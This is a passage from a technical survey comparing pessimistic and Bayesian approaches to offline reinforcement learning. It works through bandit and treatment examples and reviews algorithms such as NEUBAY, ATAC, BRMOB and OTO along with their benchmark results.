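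Let V(π, M) again be the value of policy π in environment M. The worst-case objective judges a policy by its smallest V(π, M), while the Bayesian objective uses the average:

maximize over π: the average V(π, M), weighted by P(M | data)

Suppose a hospital's usual treatment saves 79% of patients, and the hospital has no records of a new treatment that saves either 95% or 55%. Under the worst-case objective, the hospital rejects the new treatment, however likely the 95% rate is. Under the Bayesian objective, it accepts the new treatment if the probability of the 95% rate is above 60%.

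When the hospital has to choose once and cannot change course, the Bayesian objective means picking the option with the highest posterior mean, as Smith and Winkler recommended. This rule can succeed where LCB or the ordinary greedy choice fails. In Buckman and colleagues' example of 1,000 arms, the first arm has 10,000 recorded pulls and each of the others has one. Suppose the prior treats every payout rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. An arm whose only pull paid then has a posterior mean of 2/3. If the first arm pays 99% of the time and the others 1%, the first arm's posterior mean is 0.99, so the rule correctly picks it, while the greedy choice fails. If the first arm pays 10% and the others 99%, the rule correctly picks one of the others, while LCB fails.

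The same prior leads to a bad choice if the first arm pays 60% of the time and the others 1%, because it gives any arm that paid on its only pull an estimate of 2/3, which is more than 60%. A prior fitted to all the arms would prevent this mistake, since only about ten of the 999 single pulls would have paid.

### Posterior sampling without a penalty

Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, analysed both approaches. Their pessimistic algorithm judges each policy by the worst model that fits the data well. It can compete with any policy that the data cover, even if they do not cover every policy. But penalties are hard to construct outside problems with a linear structure, so they also proposed a Bayesian algorithm that does without one. It repeats two steps:

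1. *Sample.* Draw one model of the environment from the posterior.
2. *Improve.* Change the current policy slightly, in the direction that would raise its value in that model.

One sampled model may greatly overestimate the benefit of an untested treatment, but another may underestimate it, so the small policy changes based on each partly cancel. Uehara and Sun prove that the algorithm learns a nearly optimal policy from a reasonable amount of data when the data cover a good policy.

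That guarantee holds on average over environments drawn from the prior, and the worst-case guarantee is lost. A policy with a regret of 30 percentage points in 5% of those environments and none in the rest has an average regret of only 1.5 points. The average guarantee does not protect someone who is in one of the bad environments or whose prior is wrong.

### Learning after deployment

A policy trained offline still receives new observations once it is in use. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) argued in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* that it should be able to change its behaviour in response. One of their examples is a driver whose data come mostly from main roads, although a little-used side street may be faster.

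Suppose the main road takes 30 minutes, while the side street takes 15 if it is clear and 60 if it is congested, with equal probability. For a driver who has to commit to one route, the main road is better, because the side street takes 37.5 minutes on average. If the driver can turn back when the side street is congested, and the trip then takes 40 minutes in total, trying the side street takes 27.5 minutes on average, which is faster than the main road. A pessimistic policy would still avoid the side street.

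In another example, an agent has to leave a room with four doors, only one of which is unlocked. An image shows which one, but the agent has seen too few images to read it reliably. Suppose it gives the doors probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If the agent follows a fixed policy of always trying the most likely door, it gets stuck 60% of the time, because a failed attempt leaves it in the same state. An agent that remembers its failures needs two attempts on average and never more than four. An agent that chooses at random also gets out eventually, but needs about 3.8 attempts on average even with the best fixed probabilities.

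More pessimism would not help here, because the agent lacks memory. It can see the whole state but not which environment it is in, so Ghosh and colleagues treat the task as a partially observable decision problem, which they call an *epistemic POMDP*. They prove that the optimal policy generally depends on what has happened since deployment, and that even the best policy based only on the current state can do far worse. To act optimally, the agent needs only the current state and how the probabilities of the possible environments have changed.

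In the hospital example, if the good and bad cases are equally likely, the new treatment's posterior mean survival rate is 75%. The usual treatment's rate is 79%, so a hospital choosing only once would keep the usual treatment. But a hospital with 100 patients to treat in sequence could give the new treatment to the first ten and continue with it only if at least nine survive. On average, about 85% of the 100 patients would then survive.

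But if the new treatment saves only 55%, this plan leads to about three more deaths than using the usual treatment throughout. A program that ran such a test on its own would be experimenting on patients, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. The program may also learn too late to help the patient it is treating. In the sepsis data, the reward comes only at the end of a stay, so until then the program could learn only from changes in the patient's measurements.

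### One certain arm and many uncertain ones

Penalties can also be costly when no learning follows the decision. Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2024), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, studied a single choice with a fixed dataset. They measure a policy π by its *high-confidence Bayesian regret*, which is the smallest ε for which

P(value of the best arm − value of π ≤ ε | data) ≥ 1 − δ

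With δ = 0.1, the policy's regret has at most a 10% chance of exceeding ε. This probability is over the true values of the arms, given the data, whereas in the earlier proofs for LCB the true values were fixed and the data were random.

In Petrik and colleagues' main example, the value of one arm is known to be exactly 0. The other k − 1 arms have independent normal posteriors with standard deviation σ and mean βσ, where β is LCB's penalty coefficient. LCB therefore gives every arm a score of 0, and they assume that it breaks the tie by choosing the certain arm. If the other means were slightly lower, LCB would make the same choice without a tie. The greedy rule picks one of the uncertain arms because their means are higher.

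LCB's regret is the value of the best uncertain arm whenever that value is positive. All k − 1 uncertain arms are below x with probability Φ(x/σ − β)ᵏ⁻¹. Setting this equal to 1 − δ and solving for x gives

regret of LCB = σ [β + Φ⁻¹((1 − δ)^(1/(k−1)))]

For the greedy rule, the difference between another uncertain arm and the chosen one has mean 0 and standard deviation √2 σ. Allowing for all k arms at once gives

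regret of greedy ≤ √2 σ √(2 log(k/δ))

A larger coefficient β raises only LCB's regret, so the gap between the rules can grow without limit. The table gives the regrets for ten uncertain arms and δ = 0.1, calculated directly instead of from the looser upper bound.

| β | LCB | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3σ | 3.0σ |
| 2 | 4.3σ | 3.0σ |
| 11.3 | 13.6σ | 3.0σ |

The last row uses the coefficient from FlatOPO, a published LCB algorithm, for a problem of this size. The greedy rule also has large regret, because it has to pick one of ten arms that look identical and usually misses the best one.

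The example is deliberately hard for LCB, since the uncertain arms' means rise with the penalty. It proves that LCB can do much worse than the greedy rule, but not that this is typical. The mistake is still serious, because at β = 2 LCB rejects every uncertain arm even though each has about a 98% chance of being better than the certain one.

Petrik and colleagues accept that LCB suits a different goal, securing a high guaranteed reward. With a normal posterior, an arm's reward exceeds its mean minus 1.28 standard deviations with 90% probability, so choosing the arm with the highest such bound is an LCB rule. Even for this goal, a coefficient of 2 would be too large at 90% confidence. In the example with β = 2, the guaranteed reward is 0.72σ for each uncertain arm and 0 for the certain arm.

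The BRMOB algorithm minimizes an upper bound on the regret. For each arm, it adds the policy's expected shortfall relative to that arm to a multiple of the shortfall's standard deviation. It then chooses the policy that minimizes the largest of these sums. LCB penalizes only uncertainty about the arm it might choose, while BRMOB also accounts for how good the rejected arms might be.

BRMOB can also randomize. Suppose two arms have independent standard normal posteriors. A policy that always picks the same arm has a 10% chance of regret above 1.81. If it picks each arm with probability one half, that threshold falls to 1.16, because its expected reward is halfway between the two arms' values. Expected regret is 0.56 in both cases, so the benefit depends on measuring regret at a high confidence level.

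In simulations with between 5 and 100 arms, BRMOB generally had the lowest regret, especially when the posterior was wide. It performed less well when there were many more arms than features. The greedy rule beat FlatOPO, and Petrik and colleagues found no penalty coefficient that reversed this. But they calculated regret by sampling from the same posterior that the algorithms used, so the simulations don't show how the rules perform when the prior is wrong.

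### Longer simulations instead of a penalty

Until recently, most Bayesian methods for larger problems still included some pessimism. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledged that an accurate posterior over environments is unattainable in most applications, so they used a group of value functions instead. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) point out that Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm trains each value function on the group's lowest estimate, which is a form of pessimism. Their own algorithm, NEUBAY, has no uncertainty penalty.

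The first test of the idea used a bandit with two arms and 100 pulls per episode. One arm pays half the time. The dataset contains no pulls of the other, so its payout rate is unknown. Predictions from a group of reward models varied about ten times as much for the unseen arm as for the familiar one. With a large enough penalty, the agent always chose the familiar arm. An agent with no penalty tried the unseen arm and then settled on whichever arm seemed better. It earned slightly less than the pessimistic agent when the unseen arm was worse, and much more when it was better.

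Ni and colleagues also prove that there are some problems and datasets for which the Bayesian policy does better than the worst-case policy by a definite margin. In the two-armed problem used in the proof, the rarely sampled arm is the better one, as it was in Xiao and colleagues' simulations that favoured optimism.

For larger problems, NEUBAY trains 100 models of the environment and treats each as equally likely. It draws one, simulates a long stretch of experience in it, and trains a policy that remembers the whole episode. The model stays the same throughout a simulation because the true environment would too. Suppose a plan requires the same step to succeed twice, and half the models give that step a 90% chance while the rest give it 10%. With one model per simulation, the plan succeeds (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 41% of the time. Drawing a new model at every step would wrongly give 25%.

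Removing the penalty brings back the problem of overestimated values, and NEUBAY's main defence is the length of its simulations. If a simulation lasts H steps, the estimated value of its starting point is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H + γᴴ Q(last state, next action)

The model supplies the rewards during the simulation, and the final Q-value estimates the return after it ends. Overestimates are most likely in that Q-value, because the agent may never have tried any action from the last state. Its error is multiplied by γᴴ, where γ is the discount factor and H is the number of simulated steps. With γ = 0.99, γᴴ is 0.95 for five steps, 0.53 for 64 and 0.006 for 512.

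The analysis extends Sims and colleagues' account of edge-of-reach states, where short simulations end and value estimates never get corrected. Sims and colleagues lowered these estimates. NEUBAY keeps them but reduces their influence, which makes it rely more on the model, whose errors build up over a long simulation. To limit these errors, Ni and colleagues normalize the activations inside each network, which restricts how far the predicted state can move in one step.

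NEUBAY ends a simulation when its models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset, so it still uses uncertainty to keep training close to familiar states and actions. MOReL also stops at unfamiliar points, but it imposes a large negative reward there, while NEUBAY uses its ordinary value estimate.

This cutoff strongly affected the results. The average score on the 12 D4RL datasets for running and hopping robots was 80, but it fell to 23 when simulations stopped at the level of disagreement that 10% of the recorded data exceed. The shorter simulations produced severe overestimates, as expected from the analysis.

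### Where NEUBAY wins and loses

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. It had the highest average score so far on seven of them, with a statistically significant improvement on three. Its average in every group of datasets was below that of the best competing method, or of the best other model-based method for the last two groups in the table.

| Group | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best competing method |
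|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL running and hopping | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL running and hopping | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Ant mazes | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The pattern is clearer when the datasets are sorted by the quality of the recorded behaviour and by the range of states and actions they cover.

| Type of data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
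| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

The results for low-quality data fit the bandit example, because good actions are more likely to be missing from such data and an agent that avoids unfamiliar actions cannot find them. The weak results for narrow data fit the theory less well, because a Bayesian agent with an accurate posterior should do at least as well on average as a pessimistic one, whatever the coverage. Ni and colleagues suggest that the posterior is inaccurate in this case, since their models may represent uncertainty poorly when the data show little variety.

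Two datasets from partly trained policies show how uneven the results are. On medium Walker2d data, NEUBAY scored 106, a new best, while the next method scored 96. On medium Hopper data it scored 54, compared with 111 for the best method, but adding an uncertainty penalty raised its score to 106. In the ant mazes, every penalty that Ni and colleagues tried made the results much worse.

A small penalty made almost no difference to the average score on the D4RL robot datasets, while the largest one reduced it from 80 to 57. The comparison somewhat favours the version without a penalty, because the other settings had been chosen for that version. It still shows that a strong penalty is not always necessary, even when the data are limited.

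Another test removed the agent's memory, leaving a policy that sees only the current state. On the robot datasets, the score fell from 80 to 76 in D4RL and rose from 65 to 67 in NeoRL. Adapting after deployment therefore explains little of NEUBAY's performance on those tasks, where the long simulations seem to matter much more. But in the four ant mazes where NEUBAY made any progress, removing memory reduced the average score from 43 to 1.

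Ni and colleagues chose two settings separately for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, as many benchmark studies do. A hospital could not choose them this way. One setting also limits overestimation by slowing part of the learning, and the other controls the share of training data that is recorded rather than simulated. NEUBAY has no explicit penalty, but its users still have to decide how far to trust the model.

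### Ensembles as posteriors

A posterior should reflect both the data and a considered prior belief, and an ensemble of neural networks only approximates this. In the two-armed bandit, the data contain no information about the unseen arm, so the spread of predictions for it comes from the networks' design and initialization. The agent would never try the arm if all the networks happened to predict a low payout. If they all predicted a high payout for a bad arm, an agent with memory would waste pulls on it before correcting itself, and a policy without memory would never stop pulling it.

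A larger ensemble of networks can represent more possibilities. NEUBAY's average score on the D4RL robot datasets fell from 80 to 66 when it used 5 models instead of 100. But if the networks are similar, even those in a large ensemble can all make the same extrapolation error, and comparing their predictions will not reveal it.

In *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026) maintain that a Bayesian method for offline learning must ensure pessimism, but they consider the pure worst-case objective too cautious. Their algorithm draws a set of models, keeps those that predict the lowest future value q, and gives each a weight proportional to exp(−q/λ). A small λ puts almost all the weight on the model with the lowest q, while a large λ weights the retained models almost equally.

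For example, suppose three models predict values of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The ordinary average is 0.7 and the worst case is 0.5. With λ = 0.2 and all three models retained, the weights are about 67%, 24% and 9%, which gives an estimate of 0.58.

Lin and colleagues call the result a posterior belief and argue that it depends on the data because the predicted values do. However, it gives extra weight to models that predict bad results, not to models that explain the records better. The method therefore compromises between the two objectives, and λ and the number of retained models set the degree of pessimism. It protects against an overly optimistic ensemble but loses some average performance if the ensemble is accurate.

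### Should offline learning prepare for later learning?

In their September 2026 position paper *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues argue that when a policy will keep learning in use, the purpose of offline training should change to producing an *adaptive policy prior*. This is a starting policy that can remember what happens, try uncertain actions and correct its mistakes. It may adapt through memory alone, by planning ahead, or by further training.

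Ni and colleagues mainly argue that pessimism during training can make later improvement difficult. If the offline policy gives a useful action a probability of 0.001, it will try that action only once in 1,000 decisions on average. Further training may lower the probability even more, since the action is so rarely tried and rewarded. They cite similar evidence from language models, where reinforcement learning often seems to strengthen existing behaviours more than it discovers new ones.

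One of the three opposing views they consider is that pessimism should remain the first principle, because offline value estimates are prone to large errors and high-stakes uses require safety. They reply that longer simulations can also control overestimation, but accept that moderate pessimism may still be necessary. NEUBAY's developers similarly recommend restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

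Another view is that offline training should supply only a stable starting point and leave adaptation to later methods. Ni and colleagues consider this reasonable when interaction is plentiful. When interaction is scarce or expensive, they argue, a policy that starts out narrow has too little time to find better actions. This argument is weaker in medicine, where interaction is limited mainly because experiments can hurt patients. That risk makes efficient exploration valuable, but it is also a reason to explore less.

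The remaining objection is that many offline methods already adapt, for example by using an episode's history or planning ahead during deployment. Ni and colleagues reply that these methods usually still restrict themselves to behaviour found in the data, so they have little chance of discovering that an untested action is better.

Existing experiments cannot settle this disagreement, because few benchmarks measure whether a policy improves with use. Ni and colleagues propose adding up the rewards over several episodes and testing policies in a range of environments, including some that differ from the one that produced the data. The total would include both the losses from early exploration and the later gains. It would not by itself show whether the early losses were acceptable, since better outcomes for the next hundred patients could offset a few deaths among the first ten.

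## How much pessimism each rationale prescribes

The same small dataset can justify choosing any of the available actions, depending on the prior and the goal. Suppose a program must make a single choice among three arms, and each arm's rewards vary around its true mean with a standard deviation of 1. Arm A has 100 recorded rewards, which average 0.20. Arm B has one recorded reward of 0.30. Arm C has no records.

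| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.20 | 0.30 | No estimate | B |
| LCB, one standard error | 0.10 | −0.70 | No estimate | A |
| Posterior mean, prior mean 0.5 | 0.203 | 0.40 | 0.50 | C |
| Posterior mean, prior mean 0 | 0.198 | 0.15 | 0 | A |

Both priors have a variance of 1, so each counts as one extra reward equal to the prior mean. With a prior mean of 0.5, for example, A's posterior mean is (0.5 + 20)/101. The Bayesian choice is A when the prior mean is below about 0.10, B when it is between 0.10 and 0.30, and C when it is above 0.30. LCB and the second prior agree only because a prior mean of 0 gives an untried arm a lower posterior mean than A.

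Selection bias gives a good reason to doubt B. If A and B had the same true mean, B would have the higher average half the time, and that average would then be too high by 0.79 on average. In the other half, A's average would be too high by only 0.008 on average. The correction therefore falls almost entirely on B. A small correction is enough, since any penalty above 0.11 standard errors changes the choice from B to A.

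C has no average to correct, so any reason to avoid it has to come from an assumption about untried arms.

### What changes the correction

| What changes | Selection bias | Distribution shift |
|---|---|---|
| More records of the same kind | Smaller correction | No change for actions that never appear |
| More candidates | Larger simultaneous penalty, but the same posterior means under fixed independent priors | No change unless they use poorly covered actions |
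| An action has no records | No sampling error to correct | Prior or assumed worst value decides |
| More steps | Each maximum can add upward bias | More chances to leave the data |
| Goal is average return | Shrink toward the prior | Use the prior mean |
| Goal is low worst-case regret | Consider how good rejected arms could be | May favour untried arms |
| Goal is a guaranteed floor | Subtract a margin for error | Assume a bad value |
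| Learning continues after deployment | Smaller correction, since new data expose lucky estimates | Trying unsupported actions may pay |

Shrinkage and LCB penalties both get smaller with more data, but shrinkage falls faster. For an arm with an average of 0.20 and a prior mean of 0, shrinkage lowers the estimate by 0.20/(n + 1), while a penalty of one standard error lowers it by 1/√n. With 100 records, the reductions are 0.002 and 0.1; with 10,000, they are 0.00002 and 0.01. The penalty stays larger because it is sized for an error that could plausibly occur, whereas shrinkage removes only the error expected on average.

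A guarantee that has to cover all candidates at once needs a larger penalty when there are more of them. In Xiao and colleagues' formula, the penalty multiplier for k arms is √(2 log(k/δ)), where δ is the allowed chance of error. With δ at 10%, the multiplier rises from 3.0 for 10 arms to 4.3 for 1,000. Some increase is unavoidable. Xiao and colleagues prove that when m arms have about n records each, no rule can guarantee a worst-case regret below a constant times √(log m/n).

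This increase can change which arm LCB picks. Suppose another arm, D, has 25 records averaging 0.55. With 10 arms, D scores −0.06 and A −0.10, so LCB picks D. With 1,000 arms, D scores −0.31 and A −0.23, so LCB picks A, even if all 990 added arms are plainly bad. With fixed independent priors, the posterior means of A and D stay the same, because the priors already account for lucky estimates. They could change under a hierarchical prior, because the added arms would help determine that prior.

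The effect of the horizon depends on whether errors at different steps are related. Suppose a policy chooses an arm like A at each of 13 steps, with no discounting. The penalties add up to 1.3. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the total is √13 × 0.1, or 0.36, so penalizing each step separately is too cautious. If every step relies on the same estimate, the errors add up in full and the standard error is also 1.3. Longer tasks also give a policy more chances to take an action the data doesn't support. If the chance of this is 5% at each step, the chance of it happening at least once in 13 steps is 49%.

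The best arm can depend on the goal, even if the beliefs stay the same. With a prior mean of 0.5, C has the highest posterior mean. But the value that each arm exceeds with 90% probability is 0.08 for A, −0.51 for B and −0.78 for C, so A is best for someone who wants to guard against low values.

For worst-case regret, suppose that all true means lie between 0 and 1, and that A's true mean is within one standard error of its average. B and C could then be worth anything from 0 to 1. Always choosing A has a worst-case regret of 0.9, because A might be worth 0.1 when another arm is worth 1. Choosing between B and C by coin toss reduces this to 0.5. Petrik and colleagues' example of one certain arm and many uncertain ones relies on the same difference between a high worst-case value and low worst-case regret.

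Learning about an arm can increase the total reward even when only one more decision follows. With a prior mean of 0, A is the best arm to choose once, and choosing it twice earns 0.40 on average. Choosing B first, and then whichever of A and B has the higher posterior mean, earns 0.49. Starting with B lowers the average reward from the first decision by about 0.05, but what the program learns raises the average reward from the second by 0.14. With 100 decisions, trying C ten times and then keeping the better of A and C earns about 44 on average, compared with 20 for always choosing A.

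### Theoretical and tuned penalties

A valid penalty can be much larger than a useful one. Lee, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Model Selection in Batch Policy Optimization*, give an explicit penalty for linear models. If each of k arms has its own feature, it becomes

penalty = [ √(λk) + √(5k + 10√(k log(1/δ)) + 10 log(1/δ)) ] / √(n + λ)

Regularizing with λ changes the estimate as if each arm had λ additional rewards of zero. With λ = 1 and δ = 0.1, the penalties in the three-arm example are 0.97 for A, 6.9 for B and 9.8 for C, and C's is finite only because of the imaginary reward. The rule chooses A, but the penalty on A is almost ten times A's standard error.

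In practice, researchers usually choose a smaller constant by hand. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, sets its pessimism coefficient to 1 in every test environment. It also gradually reduces another setting from 1 to 0, on the grounds that training needs less pessimism as the policy improves.

The choice of constant can matter a great deal. In *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, Zhou, Qi and colleagues (2023) tested pessimistic value iteration on simulated treatment decisions with several values of its constant c. No single value worked well both when the data contained few examples of the worse actions and when the data covered all actions well. Pessimism clearly helped in the first case, but in the second the penalty was too large and regret was high.

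Their alternative replaces c with a Bayesian calculation. It fits a posterior distribution to the model's parameters and forms a *credible set*, a region that contains the true parameters with a chosen posterior probability, usually 90% or 95%. It then scores each action by its lowest predicted value over the set and picks the action with the highest score. Zhou and colleagues prove that, if the model is correct and the dataset is large enough, these scores are simultaneous lower bounds with approximately the chosen probability.

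This removes the constant, but the degree of pessimism still has to be chosen. With three separate arms, the exact calculation subtracts 2.5 posterior standard deviations from each posterior mean for a 90% credible set and 2.8 for a 95% set. The choice is A at both levels, whether the prior mean is 0 or 0.5. For 1,000 separate arms at 90%, the multiplier would be 32.5, compared with 4.3 for Xiao and colleagues' simultaneous bound, because the credible set is an ellipsoid and covering all the parameters jointly makes it very wide in each direction.

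The practical version draws parameter sets from the posterior, discards any outside the credible set, and uses the lowest remaining prediction for each action. With 1,000 draws, the lowest value for a single arm is on average about 3.2 standard deviations below its mean, so in a large model the number of draws can limit the penalty. Zhou and colleagues report that reasonable changes to the number of draws and the probability level had little effect on their results.

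In the simulations, their method performed about as well as an algorithm without pessimism when coverage was good, and better when it was poor. They also applied it to intensive-care records with the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, and it had a higher estimated reward than ordinary Q-learning or CQL. However, they ran CQL with its default settings, and all three rewards were estimated offline.

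### A guarantee against the behaviour policy

Another approach accepts that the degree of pessimism may be wrong and tries to make the mistake harmless. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, developed ATAC, which applies relative pessimism with the behaviour policy as the reference. For a policy π and a candidate value function f, let

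L(π, f) = average over the data of [f(s, π) − f(s, a)]

where f(s, π) is the value f gives to the policy's action and f(s, a) is the value it gives to the recorded one. A critic looks for the f that makes π look worst by minimizing

L(π, f) + β E(π, f)

where E is the average squared error when f is checked against the Bellman backup. The policy then maximizes L. The coefficient β works in the opposite direction to most penalties. A larger β forces the critic to fit the data more closely, which makes the method less pessimistic. At β = 0 the critic ignores the rewards and the policy imitates the data.

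With unlimited data, the learned policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy for every β ≥ 0. The true value function Qᵖ of policy π has no Bellman error, so E(π, Qᵖ) = 0. If fᵖ is the critic's choice, then

L(π, fᵖ) ≤ L(π, fᵖ) + β E(π, fᵖ) ≤ L(π, Qᵖ) = (1 − γ) × true improvement over the behaviour policy

The left inequality holds because E is never negative, and the right one because fᵖ minimizes the sum. L is therefore never more than the true improvement, up to the factor 1 − γ. The behaviour policy has L = 0 for every critic, so the policy with the highest L cannot be worse than the behaviour policy. The proof assumes that the program can represent both the behaviour policy and the true value functions.

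With N records, the guarantee holds up to an error that shrinks to zero as N grows, provided β grows more slowly than N. Competing with the best policy that the data cover still requires a suitable β, which grows in proportion to N^(2/3) in Cheng and colleagues' analysis.

In the three-arm example, the data come from choosing A 100 times and B once. If each tried arm's true value is within one standard error of its average, B could be better or worse than A. Any change in how often the program chooses B could reduce its expected reward, so worst-case relative pessimism keeps choosing B about 1% of the time, as in the data. LCB would never choose B, and the greedy rule always would.

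In tests on Hopper, ATAC improved on the behaviour policy at almost every β except very large ones. In one case, it did so for β from 0.01 to 10, while a version that lowered its estimate of the policy's value, rather than of the policy's improvement over the behaviour policy, worked only in a narrow range. But on human demonstrations with a simulated robot hand, ATAC did not match the behaviour policy even with a well-tuned β. In a pen-turning task, the demonstrations scored 208 and ATAC's final policy scored 53. Cheng and colleagues suspect that their policy class could not represent the human behaviour, which would violate an assumption of the proof.

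One suggestion is to start at β = 0 and raise it gradually while testing policies in the real environment, since each policy should be no worse than current practice. This makes online tuning safer but doesn't remove the need for it. The accompanying benchmark experiments also used online testing to select β separately for each dataset.

### Choosing the degree of pessimism during use

A program can also postpone the decision. Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022), in *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network to estimate values at every confidence level. For each δ between 0 and 1, Q(s, a, δ) is meant to be the highest number that the true value exceeds with a probability of at least 1 − δ. A small δ is more pessimistic. In the version for tables, the penalty is

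α √( log(1/δ) / max(n, 1) )

Because of the maximum in the denominator, an action with no records counts as having one, so B and C would have the same penalty at a given δ. During use, the program gives more weight to the levels whose value estimates best fit the rewards and states observed so far.

The adaptive method helped in a small gridworld where the agent moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time in training but 15% of the time in use, so risky short routes were better than the data suggested. CQL with a large penalty kept to the long route, while the adaptive agent became less pessimistic over ten attempts.

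Results on 17 Atari games were mixed. On the scale below, random play scores 0 and a standard online agent scores 100.

| Data | CQL | Fixed confidence | Adaptive confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% sample | 56.9 | 56.2 | 59.1 |
| 5% sample | 105.7 | 105.9 | 110.1 |
| First 10%, from early play | 65.8 | 64.7 | 77.8 |

The gains on the random samples are within the margin of error. The gain on early play is larger, but Agarwal and colleagues' method, which has no penalty, scored 73.8 on the same data. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from using less pessimism on data from weak players rather than from adapting the level of pessimism.

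*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a pool of policies, ranging from high predicted return to low model uncertainty, instead of one adjustable value function. In its tests, the most optimistic policy adapted best when the task changed after training, and the most pessimistic one did best when the task stayed the same. Finding the right MOPO penalty for a new task would require training and testing a policy for each candidate value. With the pool, a bandit algorithm selects a policy at every step based on the current state, and training continues on the selected policy.

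The length of the deployment also affects how much optimism is worthwhile. In *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025) studied a bandit problem in which the learner starts with m offline records and then makes T further choices. They measured regret against both the best arm and the behaviour policy.

For a single choice, LCB has the better guarantee against the behaviour policy when the data are uneven. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its expected loss is at most the sum of √mᵢ over all arms, divided by m, where mᵢ is the number of records of arm i. For A and B alone, this bound is 11/101, or about 0.11. UCB's bound is 1, because UCB may choose B. Over a long deployment, LCB's worst-case regret against the best arm grows in proportion to T, while UCB's grows only with √T.

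The OTO algorithm calculates an exploration budget before each choice, then follows UCB if the budget is positive and LCB otherwise. The budget compares a lower bound on what exploration has earned with a benchmark slightly below LCB's initial lower bound. It also includes a small credit for every past round in which OTO followed LCB and for every round still to come. A coefficient α sets the size of the credit, and at α = 0 OTO is identical to LCB.

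A longer deployment therefore calls for more optimism, but OTO does not necessarily begin with LCB. If the length is known, OTO tends to explore at the start, when many rounds remain to make up for the lost reward, and returns to LCB if the budget runs out. If the length is unknown, OTO starts with a short assumed length, doubles it each time that many rounds have passed, and explores in bursts.

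Sentenac and colleagues tested the algorithms on 20 arms, ten with 200 records each and ten with none. The recorded arms had a mean reward of 0.5. When one unrecorded arm averaged 0.75 and the other unrecorded arms 0.25, LCB's regret was 0.25 per round, or 50 over 200 rounds and 500 over 2,000. UCB did worse than LCB over 200 rounds, because it was still exploring, but much better over 2,000. When no unrecorded arm was good, LCB did better at both lengths. OTO's regret was generally between the two.

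### Tuning without online tests

All these adaptive methods learn from new outcomes. A hospital that cannot try out policies has to choose its penalty using existing records. The usual procedure is to train a policy with each candidate penalty on part of the data, then keep the policy with the highest estimated value on the rest.

*Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning* (Saito and Nomura, 2024) shows that this brings selection bias back even if every estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler's argument about choosing investments also applies to choosing settings. If 1,000 settings were equally good and their estimates had independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the highest estimate would exceed the true value by about 6.5 points on average. Estimates for similar settings share errors, so the real excess may be smaller.

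Saito and Nomura simulated choices among ten actions, with 1,000 records for training and 1,000 for validation, and tried 1,000 hyperparameter settings. They estimated each policy's value by importance weighting, which multiplies each recorded reward by the new policy's probability of taking the action divided by the behaviour policy's. With a moderately good behaviour policy, tuning raised the estimated value substantially but left the true value unchanged. With a very good one, the tuned policy was significantly worse than the behaviour policy, although it was estimated to be much better.

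A search that is better at finding high estimates can make this worse. When the behaviour policy was very good, an adaptive search algorithm found higher estimates than random search but performed worse. It tried more of the settings whose validation estimates were far too high. The search algorithm is therefore another optimizer that can exploit errors, even when each policy was trained with a pessimistic method.

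Saito and Nomura's remedy is to make the validation score pessimistic and add an incentive to imitate the behaviour policy. This improved the results, especially where ordinary tuning had done worse than the behaviour policy. But practitioners still have to choose how pessimistic to make the score. Keeping a third portion of the data for a final check would correct the estimate of the selected policy's performance, but it wouldn't change which policy was selected.

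Distribution shift can also make validation misleading. Sentenac and colleagues simulated an advertising company that selects ads with one model and trains new models on the selected ads. On held-out records of those ads, one new model had a lower prediction error than the old model (0.566 against 0.666), but on a representative sample of ads its error was much higher (0.640 against 0.394). Choosing the model with the lowest held-out error did worse than LCB, UCB and OTO in every scenario.

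Even when theory supplies the penalty coefficient, someone must choose the model it applies to, and that choice involves three sources of error. A simple model may be unable to represent the true rewards, a complex one needs more data, and models also differ in how well the records cover the features of a good policy's actions. Lee and colleagues prove a more general limit, that no offline procedure can always balance all three nearly as well as someone who knew the best model in advance. A procedure can balance any two if the third is left out of the comparison. In ordinary supervised learning, where coverage is not an issue, held-out data can usually balance the other two.

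### Changing the list of candidates

A pessimistic choice can also depend heavily on which policies are available. *Candidate-Set Sensitivity of Proximal Pessimistic Policy Selection* (Sayah Varg, Ostadmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) compared pessimistic and greedy selection among six simple policies in a simulated task. A hidden state influenced the recorded actions, and the experiment deliberately omitted information needed to correct for it. As the number of recorded trajectories rose from 2,000 to 128,000, the regret of greedy selection fell from 0.09 to zero, while the regret of pessimistic selection rose from 0.10 to 0.18. At the largest size, pessimistic selection always chose the policy that acted at random.

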